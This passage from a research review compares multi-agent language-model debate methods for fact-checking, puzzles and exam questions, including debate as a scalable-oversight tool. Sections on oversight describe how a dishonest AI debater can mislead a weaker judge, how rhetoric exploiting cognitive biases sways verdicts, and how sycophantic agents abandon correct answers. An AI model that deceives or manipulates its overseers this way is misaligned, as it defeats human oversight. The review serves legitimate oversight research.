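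The debate with disambiguation is a problem for both explanations. Its agents are equal, can pool their opinions and have more information, yet scored 8.4 points below the plain symmetric debate. Lakara and colleagues suspect that writing queries in the same response as the answer distracted the agents from their own reasoning. If so, follow-up questions that LLaVA handled badly, rather than the lack of a second opinion, may also explain part of the actor-skeptic result.

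### Results with GPT-4o

After choosing the symmetric arrangement, Lakara and colleagues replaced LLaVA with the stronger GPT-4o and tested the search and the debate separately on NewsCLIPpings:

| GPT-4o with | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70.7 | – | – |
| Image search only | 86.0 | 80.2 | 95.6 |
| Debate only | 90.2 | 90.3 | 90.1 |
| Both | 90.8 | 85.5 | 99.0 |

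For comparison, Sniffer, an earlier system that its developers trained specifically for this kind of task, scored 88.4%.

Debate seems to add 19.5 points over GPT-4o alone, far more than in most of the text experiments described earlier. Some of this gain may come from the prompt. The first prompt of the debate includes a statement that the image is real and unaltered, and instructions to look for watermarks, dates, landmarks, flags and similar details. Lakara and colleagues describe the prompt for GPT-4o alone more briefly, as a question about whether the pair is misinformation and a request to explain. The comparison between "image search only" and "both" is cleaner because only the debate differs. Debate adds 4.8 points in that comparison, though it also uses more computation.

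There is also some doubt about the "debate only" figure. The first version of the paper reported 90.17% for the full system, which included image search. The later version reports 90.2% for debate without search and 90.8% for the full system. The two results may just be close, but if the 90.2% came from a system with image search, there would be no evidence that debate alone does so well.

Taken at face value, the table shows that the search hardly changes GPT-4o's accuracy in a debate but considerably changes the kind of errors it makes. If the test is balanced, debate alone misses about 10% of the misleading pairs and wrongly flags about 10% of the genuine ones. Debate with the search misses only 1% but wrongly flags about 17%. An editor who checks every warning may prefer debate with the search, but it would be a poor basis for removing posts automatically.

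Lakara and colleagues also ran the system on VERITE and MMFakeBench, two collections of misinformation that combines images and text. Accuracy on these collections needs a different baseline. Always answering "misinformation" would score 66.2% on the combined VERITE set, compared with 50% on NewsCLIPpings.

The comparison of roles used only LLaVA, which scored 57.1% on NewsCLIPpings without a debate. A weak model may make a poor skeptic or a confusing advocate, so the large deficits for fixed roles may not carry over to stronger models. Nobody has repeated the comparison with GPT-4o in the same system.

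### Convincing explanations, right or wrong

Debates also produce explanations, and Lakara and colleagues tested whether these help people. Thirty volunteers, including BBC journalists and Oxford students and professors, judged ten image-caption pairs without internet access. They then read MAD-Sherlock's explanation of each pair and could revise their answers. Average accuracy rose from 60.3% to 76.7%. Journalists improved from 70.0% to 82.2%, AI academics from 60.7% to 79.3%, and the other volunteers from 56.7% to 71.7%.

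The system was right about eight of the ten pairs, so a participant who always copied it would have scored 80%. Only the journalists averaged higher. Half of the 30 participants switched to the wrong answer when the system called a genuine pair misinformation, and six did when it accepted a misleading pair. No group in the study read explanations from a single model, so the study cannot show that debate made the explanations more helpful or persuasive.

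### The case for making agents disagree

The main argument for assigning sides is that it guarantees an objection when agents can otherwise agree too easily. MAD-Sherlock's prompts had to discourage such agreement. Agents running on the same model often start with the same answer, which leaves nothing to discuss. Even when they differ, one may give in out of agreeableness. In the committees Qian studied, members given no instruction about tone reported strong agreement in 65% to 92% of their replies.

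*Multi-Agent Dialectical Refinement for Enhanced Argument Classification* (2026) applies a selective form of this idea in MAD-ACC, a system that labels the parts of an argument, such as claims and premises. A manager agent first estimates the probability of each label. The system then randomly assigns the two most probable labels to a proponent and an opponent, and a judge decides after they debate. One agent therefore always defends the second most probable label, but no agent has to defend one that the manager rates as very implausible. Random assignment also prevents the most probable label from always going to the same debater, which matters if the judge favours either the proponent or the opponent.

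According to *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), MAD-ACC did better than every single-agent method that needs no training. Fixed sides can therefore be part of a successful classifier, but a comparison with single agents does not show whether they work better than free discussion.

The tasks may also explain some of the difference. In argument labelling, the judge can reread the disputed sentence, and two advocates help by pointing out different features. In MAD-Sherlock, the evidence is a photograph and news reports, and the judge depends on what the debaters choose to mention. Forced opposition seems more promising where the judge can check the arguments.

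### Changing how agreeable the debaters are

If easy agreement is the problem, making agents more independent should help even without assigned sides. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tested this on multiple-choice questions with two models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They first ran ordinary debates of five rounds, with and without a judge. The debaters had the same prompts in both cases and could always change their answers. The table shows accuracy in percent on 1,000 questions from MMLU Pro, a test of broad knowledge:

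| Debaters | Best single model | Free debate | Free debate with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.5 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| Two Llama | 62.9 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 66.5 | 65.8 | 72.3 |
| Three Qwen | 66.5 | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 66.5 | 73.0 | 74.2 |

A judge adds between 3.6 and 6.5 points with two debaters but about one point with three, probably because three agents can settle a lasting disagreement by majority, while two need somebody to break the tie. The judge was always Qwen, so the two Llama debaters also had help from a better model, and the result was still slightly below Qwen alone.

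The judge in these experiments could read the whole question, and judging did no harm. This suggests that the judged version of MAD-Sherlock did badly because of its fixed sides or its judge's lack of evidence, rather than because a judge made the decision. The inference is tentative because these experiments used text exam questions, which are a different task.

Yao and colleagues then wrote instructions for the debaters at eight levels of agreeableness. A level 1 "troublemaker" reasons independently and readily disagrees, while a level 8 "peacemaker" puts harmony above accuracy. They tried every combination of levels in two-agent debates. The worst combinations usually had two very agreeable agents. On MMLU Pro, the best and worst combinations of Qwen and Llama differed by 5.9 points.

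The improvement over ordinary prompts was much smaller. On CommonsenseQA, a set of about 1,200 everyday questions, two Qwen agents scored 83.6% with ordinary prompts and 83.9% with the best combination of personalities, a difference of three questions. Qwen debating Llama improved from 81.0% to 82.1%. Some of this gain is probably luck, since Yao and colleagues picked the best of dozens of combinations on the same questions. A single Qwen agent scored 85.5%, higher than the two-agent debate with any combination of personalities.

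The paper recommends mixing peacemakers and troublemakers, as most of the best combinations did. Debates between Qwen and Llama on CommonsenseQA were an exception and went best with two troublemakers. Agreeableness can also be useful, because an agent that never gives way cannot adopt a correct answer from its partner.

These results support the concern behind forced opposition, that agents agree too easily, more than they support fixing each agent's side. Yao and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.90) between how often agents abandoned correct answers and how sycophantic, or excessively agreeable, a separate model judged their replies to be. But a troublemaker is still allowed to change its answer in response to a good argument, unlike an advocate with a fixed side. The experiments therefore favour instructions against easy agreement, like the one in MAD-Sherlock, over a ban on changing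 sides.

### Giving criticism to separate agents

*WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) separates critics from the agents that answer, as the actor-skeptic debate does, but uses more agents on each side. Solvers look at a picture puzzle and propose answers with their reasoning. Reflectors mark each solution as wrong, uncertain or correct and explain why. An orchestrator, also a language model, summarises the criticism and turns it into questions for each solver in the next round. The debate ends when all the solvers agree and all the reflectors accept the answer, or after eight rounds.

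A statistical step then chooses the final answer. It extends the Dawid–Skene method, which researchers use to combine answers from unreliable human annotators. The method uses the pattern of agreement across many puzzles to estimate how often each agent errs, so it doesn't require the correct answers. It gives less weight to agents that seem to answer at random. WISE estimates error rates for solvers and reflectors together.

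Cherian and colleagues tested the system on SMART-840, a set of 840 puzzles from children's mathematics competitions. One of the comparison methods, RECONCILE, lets different models discuss as equals and weights their votes by stated confidence. Both multi-model systems in this table use GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemma 3:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one answer | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1, self-consistency | 63.2 |
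| RECONCILE, three equal models | 62.0 |
| WISE with a majority vote | 63.9 |
| WISE with its own statistical step | 68.1 |

WISE beats RECONCILE by 6.1 points with the same models, but 4.2 of those points disappear when a plain majority vote replaces WISE's statistical step. Separate roles can account for at most the remaining 1.9 points, because the two systems also differ in other ways, such as the orchestrator's questions. With majority voting, WISE is also less than one point ahead of repeated samples from GPT-4.1.

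The quality of the critics affects accuracy. With GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 as both solvers and reflectors, WISE scored 67.7%. When weaker models replaced them as reflectors, the score fell to 61.7%, about one point above GPT-4.1 alone. This may help explain the actor-skeptic result, where LLaVA criticised another instance of LLaVA.

Questions, however, helped in WISE. Accuracy fell by three to four points when the orchestrator only summarised the criticism, though WISE tested this only on the puzzles for the youngest pupils. In MAD-Sherlock, the agents wrote their own queries while also answering, and did worse. It may be better to leave the questions to a separate agent, although the two systems' tasks have little in common.

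### Different roles or different models

It is hard to tell what roles contribute when different models play them. In WISE's tests on SMART-840, GPT-4o scored 42.4% alone and 47.7% when it played both solver and reflector. The score rose to 51.5% with o1-mini and Phi-4 as the reflectors, although neither can see images and both had to rely on GPT-4o's written description. The division into roles doesn't explain the whole gain of 9.1 points, because 3.8 of those points came when other models took over the reviewing.

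Cherian and colleagues also tested roles and models separately on SMART-840++, a set of 825 new variants of 55 puzzles. GPT-4.1 scored 17.7% alone and 18.2% in both roles, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 18.1% alone and 17.5% in both roles. When the two models shared both roles, the score was 26.9%. These results are only weak evidence that the models matter and the roles do not. The original puzzles have five answer options, and if the variants do too, random guessing would score 20%. The single models would then be doing no better than chance, so the test could hardly show whether roles help them. The study also didn't test the two models discussing as equals, so the improvement could still depend on having both different models and different roles.

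The same assigned role may also produce more opposition when the models differ. Qian told committee members to stress-test one another's positions. In two-member committees with a single underlying model, most replies then shifted only from strong to qualified agreement, and 12% leaned towards disagreement. In committees with models from different developers, 43.7% of replies leaned towards disagreement. In Qian's debates, however, this added opposition rarely changed a member's final choice.

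Mixing models does not always help either. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen and Llama debating freely scored 81.0%, below both two Qwen agents (83.6%) and two Llama agents (83.7%). *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports that accuracy varies substantially with which model gets which role, and proposes a preliminary round that matches models to roles for each question. A fair test of roles with mixed models would therefore have to swap the models between roles and also let the same models discuss without roles. MAD-Sherlock uses LLaVA for every debater, which makes its comparison of roles easier to interpret but leaves open whether a different model would have made a better skeptic.

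## Judges and readers who know less than the debaters

In MAD-Sherlock and WISE, agents argue to improve answers they could have given alone. Researchers also use debate to help a judge who could not find or verify the answer without help. Qian calls this debate for oversight, and fact-checking often resembles it. Few people who read the claim that strong liquor prevents COVID-19 can assess the medical evidence themselves, so they depend on what the debaters tell them.

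### Why a lie should be hard to defend

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose work people can no longer check directly. Two equally capable agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks as the winner the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, training agents to win also trains them to be honest.

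Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater only has to keep answering the other's last statement with the best objection, until they reach a point that the judge can settle. The judge therefore does not have to know every advantage of both places.

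Counting prime numbers is a more exact example of the same idea. Suppose Alice gives a false total for the primes below about a million. She must also give a false count for at least one half of that range, and Bob says which half. Alice has to split that half again, and after some 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge can catch the false total by adding, subtracting and testing whether that one number is prime. Irving and colleagues proved a general version. With perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single answer without a debate can settle only problems in NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check.

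The proof relies on an honest debater who may need an exponential number of steps, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a far smaller, polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent with exponential resources.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each digit, identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were random. In the debate, an honest agent and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, three each. The honest agent won on 88.9% of the images, but only 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit in advance. Committing to a claim thus made lying harder, which is an argument for the fixed sides in Debate-to-Detect.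 But Debate-to-Detect forces an agent to lie, whereas agents in the 2018 proposal choose their own answers and may even choose the same one.

### When a lie can win

The claim fails when the judge cannot check the disputed point. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip, which two agents cannot usefully debate if nobody ever shows the coin. The doctor's interview in the liquor debate is similar, because the judges never see it and have to decide which team describes it correctly.

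A judge may also believe the lie before the debate starts. People tend to accept an argument when they already find its conclusion plausible (belief bias). Irving and colleagues worried that no reply would then change the judge's mind. They were also unsure how well debate handles questions that require combining many pieces of weak evidence, since a debate follows one line of argument at a time.

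Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, showed that debaters' desire to win does not guarantee an informative debate. If the judge ignores the debaters, neither gains anything by being informative, and as long as both talk nonsense, the judge is right to ignore them. This situation is stable because nobody can do better by changing course alone, and the judge errs exactly as often as without a debate. This is a possible worst case, and Chen and colleagues note that it is compatible with experiments in which debate helped. They also warn that real judges, who do listen, can end up worse off than with no debate. They found that some debaters misstated the task's requirements and made overconfident claims.

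People are open to this kind of influence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read an AI debate about a detective story and choose between the culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric designed to exploit common biases. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study used only rhetoric that had already swayed at least one language model, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

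### Debaters who have read a story that the judge has not

To test debate as an oversight method, researchers need debaters who know more than the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had debaters read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and argue for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge saw the question, the two answers and three rounds of argument, but not the story.

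The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. The judge was instructed to trust only the marked quotations. A debater could still choose misleading quotations but could not pass off an invented one as genuine.

Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions before deciding. The researchers assign the adviser the correct answer half the time and the wrong one half the time, without telling the judge which. Transcripts of both kinds had the same limit of 900 words. The table shows the judges' accuracy in percent:

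| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

The model judge scored 92.5% when it could read the whole story, so debate recovered much of the accuracy it lost by not reading it. In an earlier study, people who had the text scored 89% on similar questions, about the same as the human judges here scored after a debate. When the human judges chose the wrong answer, it was usually because the honest debater had argued weakly or picked poor quotations.

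Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. Greater persuasiveness made the judge more accurate in debates but less accurate with a consultant, who has no opponent even when arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, the honest side also becomes more persuasive and can expose the other.

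These results depend on the marked quotations. Khan and colleagues expected that without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not detect it. Debate-to-Detect has no such safeguard.

### When nothing is hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the benefit remains when the judge has the same information as the debaters but is less capable. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three were reading tasks with an article hidden from the judge, five were text questions on subjects such as mathematics and logic, and one included images that the judge could also see. Gemini Pro 1.5 was used for the debaters, and four different models were tested as the judge.

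Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat because the adviser is wrong half the time. A harder test is whether judges do better with a debate than alone. When the article was hidden from the judges, three of the four did, all except the weakest, Gemma 7B. All four did best when they could read the article themselves. On the text questions without an article, only GPT-3.5 clearly improved with debate. Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, while Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging debates between copies of itself, did better alone. Debate made no significant difference on the task with images.

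In open consultancy, a fairer version of consultancy, the adviser defends the answer it would have chosen itself. The judge was about as convinced when the adviser was wrong as when it was right. Kenton and colleagues compared this with open debate, in which a second agent always opposes the chosen answer. In the debate, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. Because the adviser was right on 84% of the text questions without an article, the debate did not raise overall accuracy. The strongest judge did about equally well in both formats, and the weaker judges did worse in the debate.

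More recent work has examined when debate helps without hidden information. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic could agree or disagree with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Compared with open consultancy, adding the critic raised macro F1 by 14 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

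In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked the critic's objections itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge mostly summarised what it had read. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement over a single critique. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three.

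Very weak judges may need a different format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. With one pair of models, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 points on average compared with debate. The two stronger judges' accuracy fell by 3.7 and 2.8 points, perhaps because they could learn more from the conflict.

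### Disputed claims and people with strong views

Judges have little reason to favour an answer in advance when the question is about a story or puzzle, but they often do when it is about disputed news. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore recruited people with strong views on COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 who broadly accepted the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks.

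Participants first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters on opposite sides or a single GPT-4o consultant, who argued for the correct answer half the time, and answered again. The debaters and consultants had source documents to cite. Each format had 448 sessions, with these accuracies in percent:

| Participants | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
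|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. The paper's headline improvement of 15.2% for people with mainstream views is the difference between final accuracy after debate (71.1%) and after consultancy (55.9%). More than half of that gap arose because consultancy lowered accuracy and the consultancy group started out slightly less accurate. For sceptics, the gap of 4.7 points is not statistically significant.

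Consultants did the most damage when they were wrong and the participant had been right. Only 49.3% of those participants kept their correct answer. Among participants with mainstream views, 22.9% of consultancy sessions ended with a switch from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates.

It is less clear that debate overcame false beliefs, because the sceptics began almost as accurate as the others. Their general views seem to have had little influence on how they judged these claims. Confidence also remained a poor guide to the truth. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25. Debate did slightly better, at 0.231, and consultancy did worse, at 0.335.

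*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a stricter test of prior beliefs. The researchers chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments and balanced the participants so that about half started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each participant read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about a more specific claim. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and it finished only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing.

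Votes among several people who had read the same debate did better, rising from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Irving and colleagues had suggested majority votes as a remedy for biased judges. Letting the participants discuss the debate before answering again brought no further improvement.

Language models were less reliable judges than this pattern suggests. When they were given no prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. In Rahman and colleagues' study, however, GPT-4o judged the COVID-19 debates about as well as people did (69.8% against 70.1%), and reached 78.5% when it played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. Debaters in that study could cite documents that the judge did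 not have, so the difference fits Kenton and colleagues' results, although the topics and models also differed.

### ED2D: a staged debate with evidence

If debates help most when they give the judge new, checkable information, a fact-checking debate should include such information. ED2D, the successor to Debate-to-Detect by Han, Ma and colleagues, keeps the opposing teams and the stages but adds a search for evidence during the free debate and the judgement. GPT-4o picks out up to five people, things or concepts in the claim, and the system looks them up on Wikipedia. GPT-4o then labels each retrieved passage as supporting, refuting or neutral towards the claim. Debaters use the supporting and refuting passages in their arguments, and the judges also receive the neutral ones.

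One test claim was that flushing an open toilet spreads germs through the air. The affirmative team cited scientific summaries from Wikipedia about airborne droplets. The negative team replied that little evidence showed these droplets make people ill. The judges correctly sided with the affirmative team.

Han, Ma and colleagues gave the simpler methods a comparable search for evidence, so readers can separate the effect of the evidence from that of the staged debate. The table shows F1 in percent. Snopes25 is the set of 448 Snopes claims from 2025.

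| Method | Weibo21 | FakeNewsDataset | Snopes25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 67.28 | 67.09 | 64.13 |
| Direct prompting with evidence | 73.73 | 73.21 | 69.84 |
| Self-reflection with evidence | 78.99 | 76.40 | 71.87 |
| Plain two-sided debate with evidence | 78.95 | 77.57 | 72.92 |
| Debate-to-Detect, no evidence | 81.97 | 81.94 | 76.89 |
| ED2D | 83.18 | 83.41 | 80.40 |

Evidence adds about six points to direct prompting but only 1.2 to 3.5 points to Debate-to-Detect. The largest of those gains, on Snopes25, amounts to 17 more correct labels. ED2D still leads a plain debate with evidence by 4.2 to 7.5 points, so the stages and the panel of judges still help when the debaters can search for evidence. Some of the gain on Snopes25 may come from corrections that Wikipedia's editors had already added, which would not be available to a system checking a rumour on the day it appears.

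### What happens to readers when the verdict is wrong

Even if a system's verdicts are usually accurate, how far readers should trust its explanations depends on whether they can tell a good explanation from a bad one. Han, Ma and colleagues tested this with 200 native English speakers, each of whom judged ten true and ten false claims from Snopes25. Half of the participants saw only claims ED2D had labelled correctly, and the other half saw only claims it had labelled wrongly.

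Within each half, 25 people saw the claims alone and 25 saw ED2D's verdict with the full debate and the evidence. Another 25 read the fact-check that Snopes had published, and the last 25 read both explanations. The researchers warned everybody that some explanations might be unreliable AI output and paid a bonus for accuracy. The table shows how often readers judged the claims correctly, in percent:

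| ED2D's verdict and type of claim | Claim alone | ED2D | Snopes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, false claims | 63.6 | 80.4 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| Correct, true claims | 67.4 | 81.2 | 88.8 | 92.4 |
| Wrong, false claims | 59.6 | 42.0 | 81.2 | 68.0 |
| Wrong, true claims | 68.8 | 52.0 | 82.8 | 75.6 |

A correct ED2D verdict raised readers' accuracy by 14 to 17 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 17 to 18. Readers therefore followed the system about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right, despite the warning and the bonus. Many of the volunteers who read MAD-Sherlock's explanations did the same. A wrong ED2D verdict also raised readers' average willingness to share false claims from 3.09 to 3.55 on a seven-point scale.

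When ED2D supported a false claim, an expert correction from Snopes only partly undid the effect on readers. Those who read only the Snopes article were right 81.2% of the time, compared with 68.0% for those who also read the debate. A platform that shows automated debates next to professional fact-checks could therefore make the fact-checks less effective.

ED2D probably still helps on balance. It correctly labelled 203 of the 252 false claims and 146 of the 196 true ones. If the claims in the experiment were typical, readers with ED2D would correctly judge about 73% of false claims and 74% of true ones, compared with 63% and 68% without help. A reader who copied every verdict would be right 77.9% of the time, so reading the arguments evidently did not help people tell when to disagree with the system.

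The experiment cannot show how much of this influence came from the debate, because no group saw the verdict without it. Participants in the study by Rahman and colleagues read both sides without a verdict and rarely abandoned correct answers. For a reader, ED2D may be closer to consultancy, since it gives a verdict and presents the debate as support. Showing people the same debates with and without the verdict would test this, but neither study did so.

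Some of the benefit may last once the explanations are gone. People who had read correct ED2D explanations later judged ten new claims without help and got 75.9% right, compared with 66.9% for those who had read none. The paper gives 78.6% for the Snopes group, but its separate figures for true and false claims (78.4% and 84.8%) imply 81.6%. Han, Ma and colleagues did not run this follow-up with people who had read wrong verdicts, so we don't know whether those people became worse at judging new claims.

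## Debate compared with one model given the same computation

A debate between three agents over two rounds produces six answers to one question. If it beats a single prompt, the arguments may have helped, but the extra attempts or the chance to revise may account for the whole gain. Han and colleagues did not test this for Debate-to-Detect, because they compared its 14 agents only with methods that used less computation. A matched baseline would test it by giving one model the same information and the same amount of computation but no opponent.

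### What a vote gains without any argument

If three independent answers each have a 70% chance of being right, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine answers, the figure is 90.1%. These gains require no debate, so a debate that raises accuracy from 70% to 78% has done no better than a majority vote among three independent answers.

Samples from one model gain less than this, because they share errors. Suppose a model labels 70% of posts correctly on average but has learned something false about the subject of every fifth post. On those posts each sample is right only 10% of the time, and on the others 85% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote in percent:

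| Samples | Independent errors | Shared misconception on a fifth of posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 75.7 |
| 9 | 90.1 | 79.6 |
| Very many | 100 | 80 |

Even with unlimited samples, voting cannot raise the second model's accuracy above 80%. Voting favors the answer the model already gives most often, so on the posts with the misconception, taking three votes lowers accuracy from 10% to 2.8%. To outperform voting, debate would have to correct these errors.

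How much voting helps also depends on the number of possible answers. Wrong answers to an arithmetic problem scatter over many numbers, so the right one can win with far fewer than half the votes. When the only labels are "real" and "fake", all the wrong votes fall on the same label, so voting helps only on posts where the model is right more than half the time.

### Counting the computation

Researchers match budgets by model calls, tokens or estimated running time. The choice affects the result because agents in a debate read much more than they write. In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), ten copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B worked on mathematics problems. They wrote 2,428 tokens per problem when debating and 2,336 when each revised its answer alone, but they read 15,812 tokens when debating and 3,060 when working alone. The two methods look nearly equal if researchers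 count only the tokens written, although debate processes 3.4 times as many tokens in total.

Reading also leaves less room for reasoning. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) considers a model that can handle a fixed number of tokens at once. A lone agent can use all the tokens left after the question and other fixed text for its own reasoning. A debater that reads n − 1 messages of m tokens each has (n − 1)m fewer. If the messages add nothing useful, debate can at best match self-consistency. Debate does better only if the messages raise the accuracy the model can reach by more than the lost reasoning lowers it. *PACE* (2026) reviews several matched comparisons and reports that self-consistency equalled or beat debate in 93% of the settings they tested.

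Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, reach a similar conclusion from information theory. By the data processing inequality, rewriting a text cannot add information about the answer. An agent's message is in effect a rewrite of what the agent has read, so a single agent that uses its whole context perfectly loses nothing by working alone. Real models do not use long contexts perfectly, so the argument alone does not show that a single agent will do as well in practice. The argument also does not apply when the debaters have documents that the single model lacks.

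### Debate as a fair game

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) give a different theoretical reason to expect debate to do no better than voting. In their model, an agent keeps a tally for each possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. The agent picks an answer at random, with probability equal to its belief in that answer. It then sees the previous round's answers and adds one to an answer's tally for each agent that gave it.

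Suppose three identical agents each start with a tally of 7 for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, which gives each a 70% chance of answering correctly. On average, 2.1 of their three answers are right. If each agent adds all three answers to its tally, including its own, the average new tally for the right answer is 9.1 out of 13, which is still 70%. But a single round can change an agent's chance of answering correctly. Three right answers raise it to 10/13, or 77%, and only one right answer lowers it to 8/13, or 62%.

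Choi and colleagues prove this in general. If pₜ is an agent's belief in the right answer after round t, then E[pₜ | αₜ₋₁] = pₜ₋₁, where αₜ₋₁ is the tallies before the round and E is the average over the round's possible outcomes. This makes the belief a martingale, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, which goes up and down but has no tendency to grow. The theorem requires that an agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents it reads, which holds when identical agents all read one another.

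Waiting until after an exchange to vote adds nothing in this model. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right 78.4% of the time, compared with 78.0% after one exchange. Accuracy falls slightly because the agents have all read the same answers, which makes them more likely to make the same mistake.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that agents only count one another's answers and never weigh the reasons for them. An agent that can check a calculation will give a valid solution more weight than an invalid one, so its belief in the right answer will rise on average. The theorem therefore describes debates in which agents treat one another's answers as votes, and experiments are needed to determine whether real models do this.

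Debates with unequal roles break other assumptions:

- An advocate with a fixed side does not update towards what it reads.
- A judge may decide by the quality of the arguments, whereas the model ends with a vote.
- Retrieved evidence can shift beliefs towards the truth, because what a reliable source reports depends on what is true.
- Agents with different starting beliefs need not follow the theorem individually, although their pooled belief still does if they all read one another and have tallies of equal size.

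The theorem does not cover debates that use roles, judges or evidence, and none of this shows that they help. A judge can be misled, and a false document can move every agent toward a wrong answer.

### Voting against debate on seven tasks

Choi and colleagues also compared the methods in experiments with five agents. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, as accuracy in percent:

| Task | One agent | Vote of five | Debate, two rounds | Debate, five rounds |
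|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 83.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 47.6 |
| Sentence completion | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| Choosing the better of two texts | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 50.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |

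Voting has the best average and uses the least computation. It needs five answers per question, while a two-round debate needs 15, because every agent answers once before the debate and again in each round. However, Qwen's average depends heavily on 100 arithmetic questions. Without them, voting scores 73.2% and the two-round debate 73.4%. With Llama 3.1 8B, voting still leads by 2.5 points without the arithmetic questions.

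The paper also reports that individual agents' average accuracy stays roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. This is true of most tasks, though on formal logic Qwen's average falls from 49.4% in round 1 to 40.5% in round 5. The round-by-round figures also seem to leave out the most damaging step, the first exchange of answers. Single Qwen agents average 81.4% on arithmetic and 87.1% on GSM8K, but the debaters average only 54.0% and 77.4% in round 1, which in the paper's notation comes after that exchange. If that reading is right, seeing other agents' answers greatly lowered accuracy on these two tasks, and the loss is too large to fit the theorem's prediction.

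Choi and colleagues tried to steer debate towards correct answers by letting agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised Qwen's average after two rounds by about three points, but it was still slightly below that of a plain vote.

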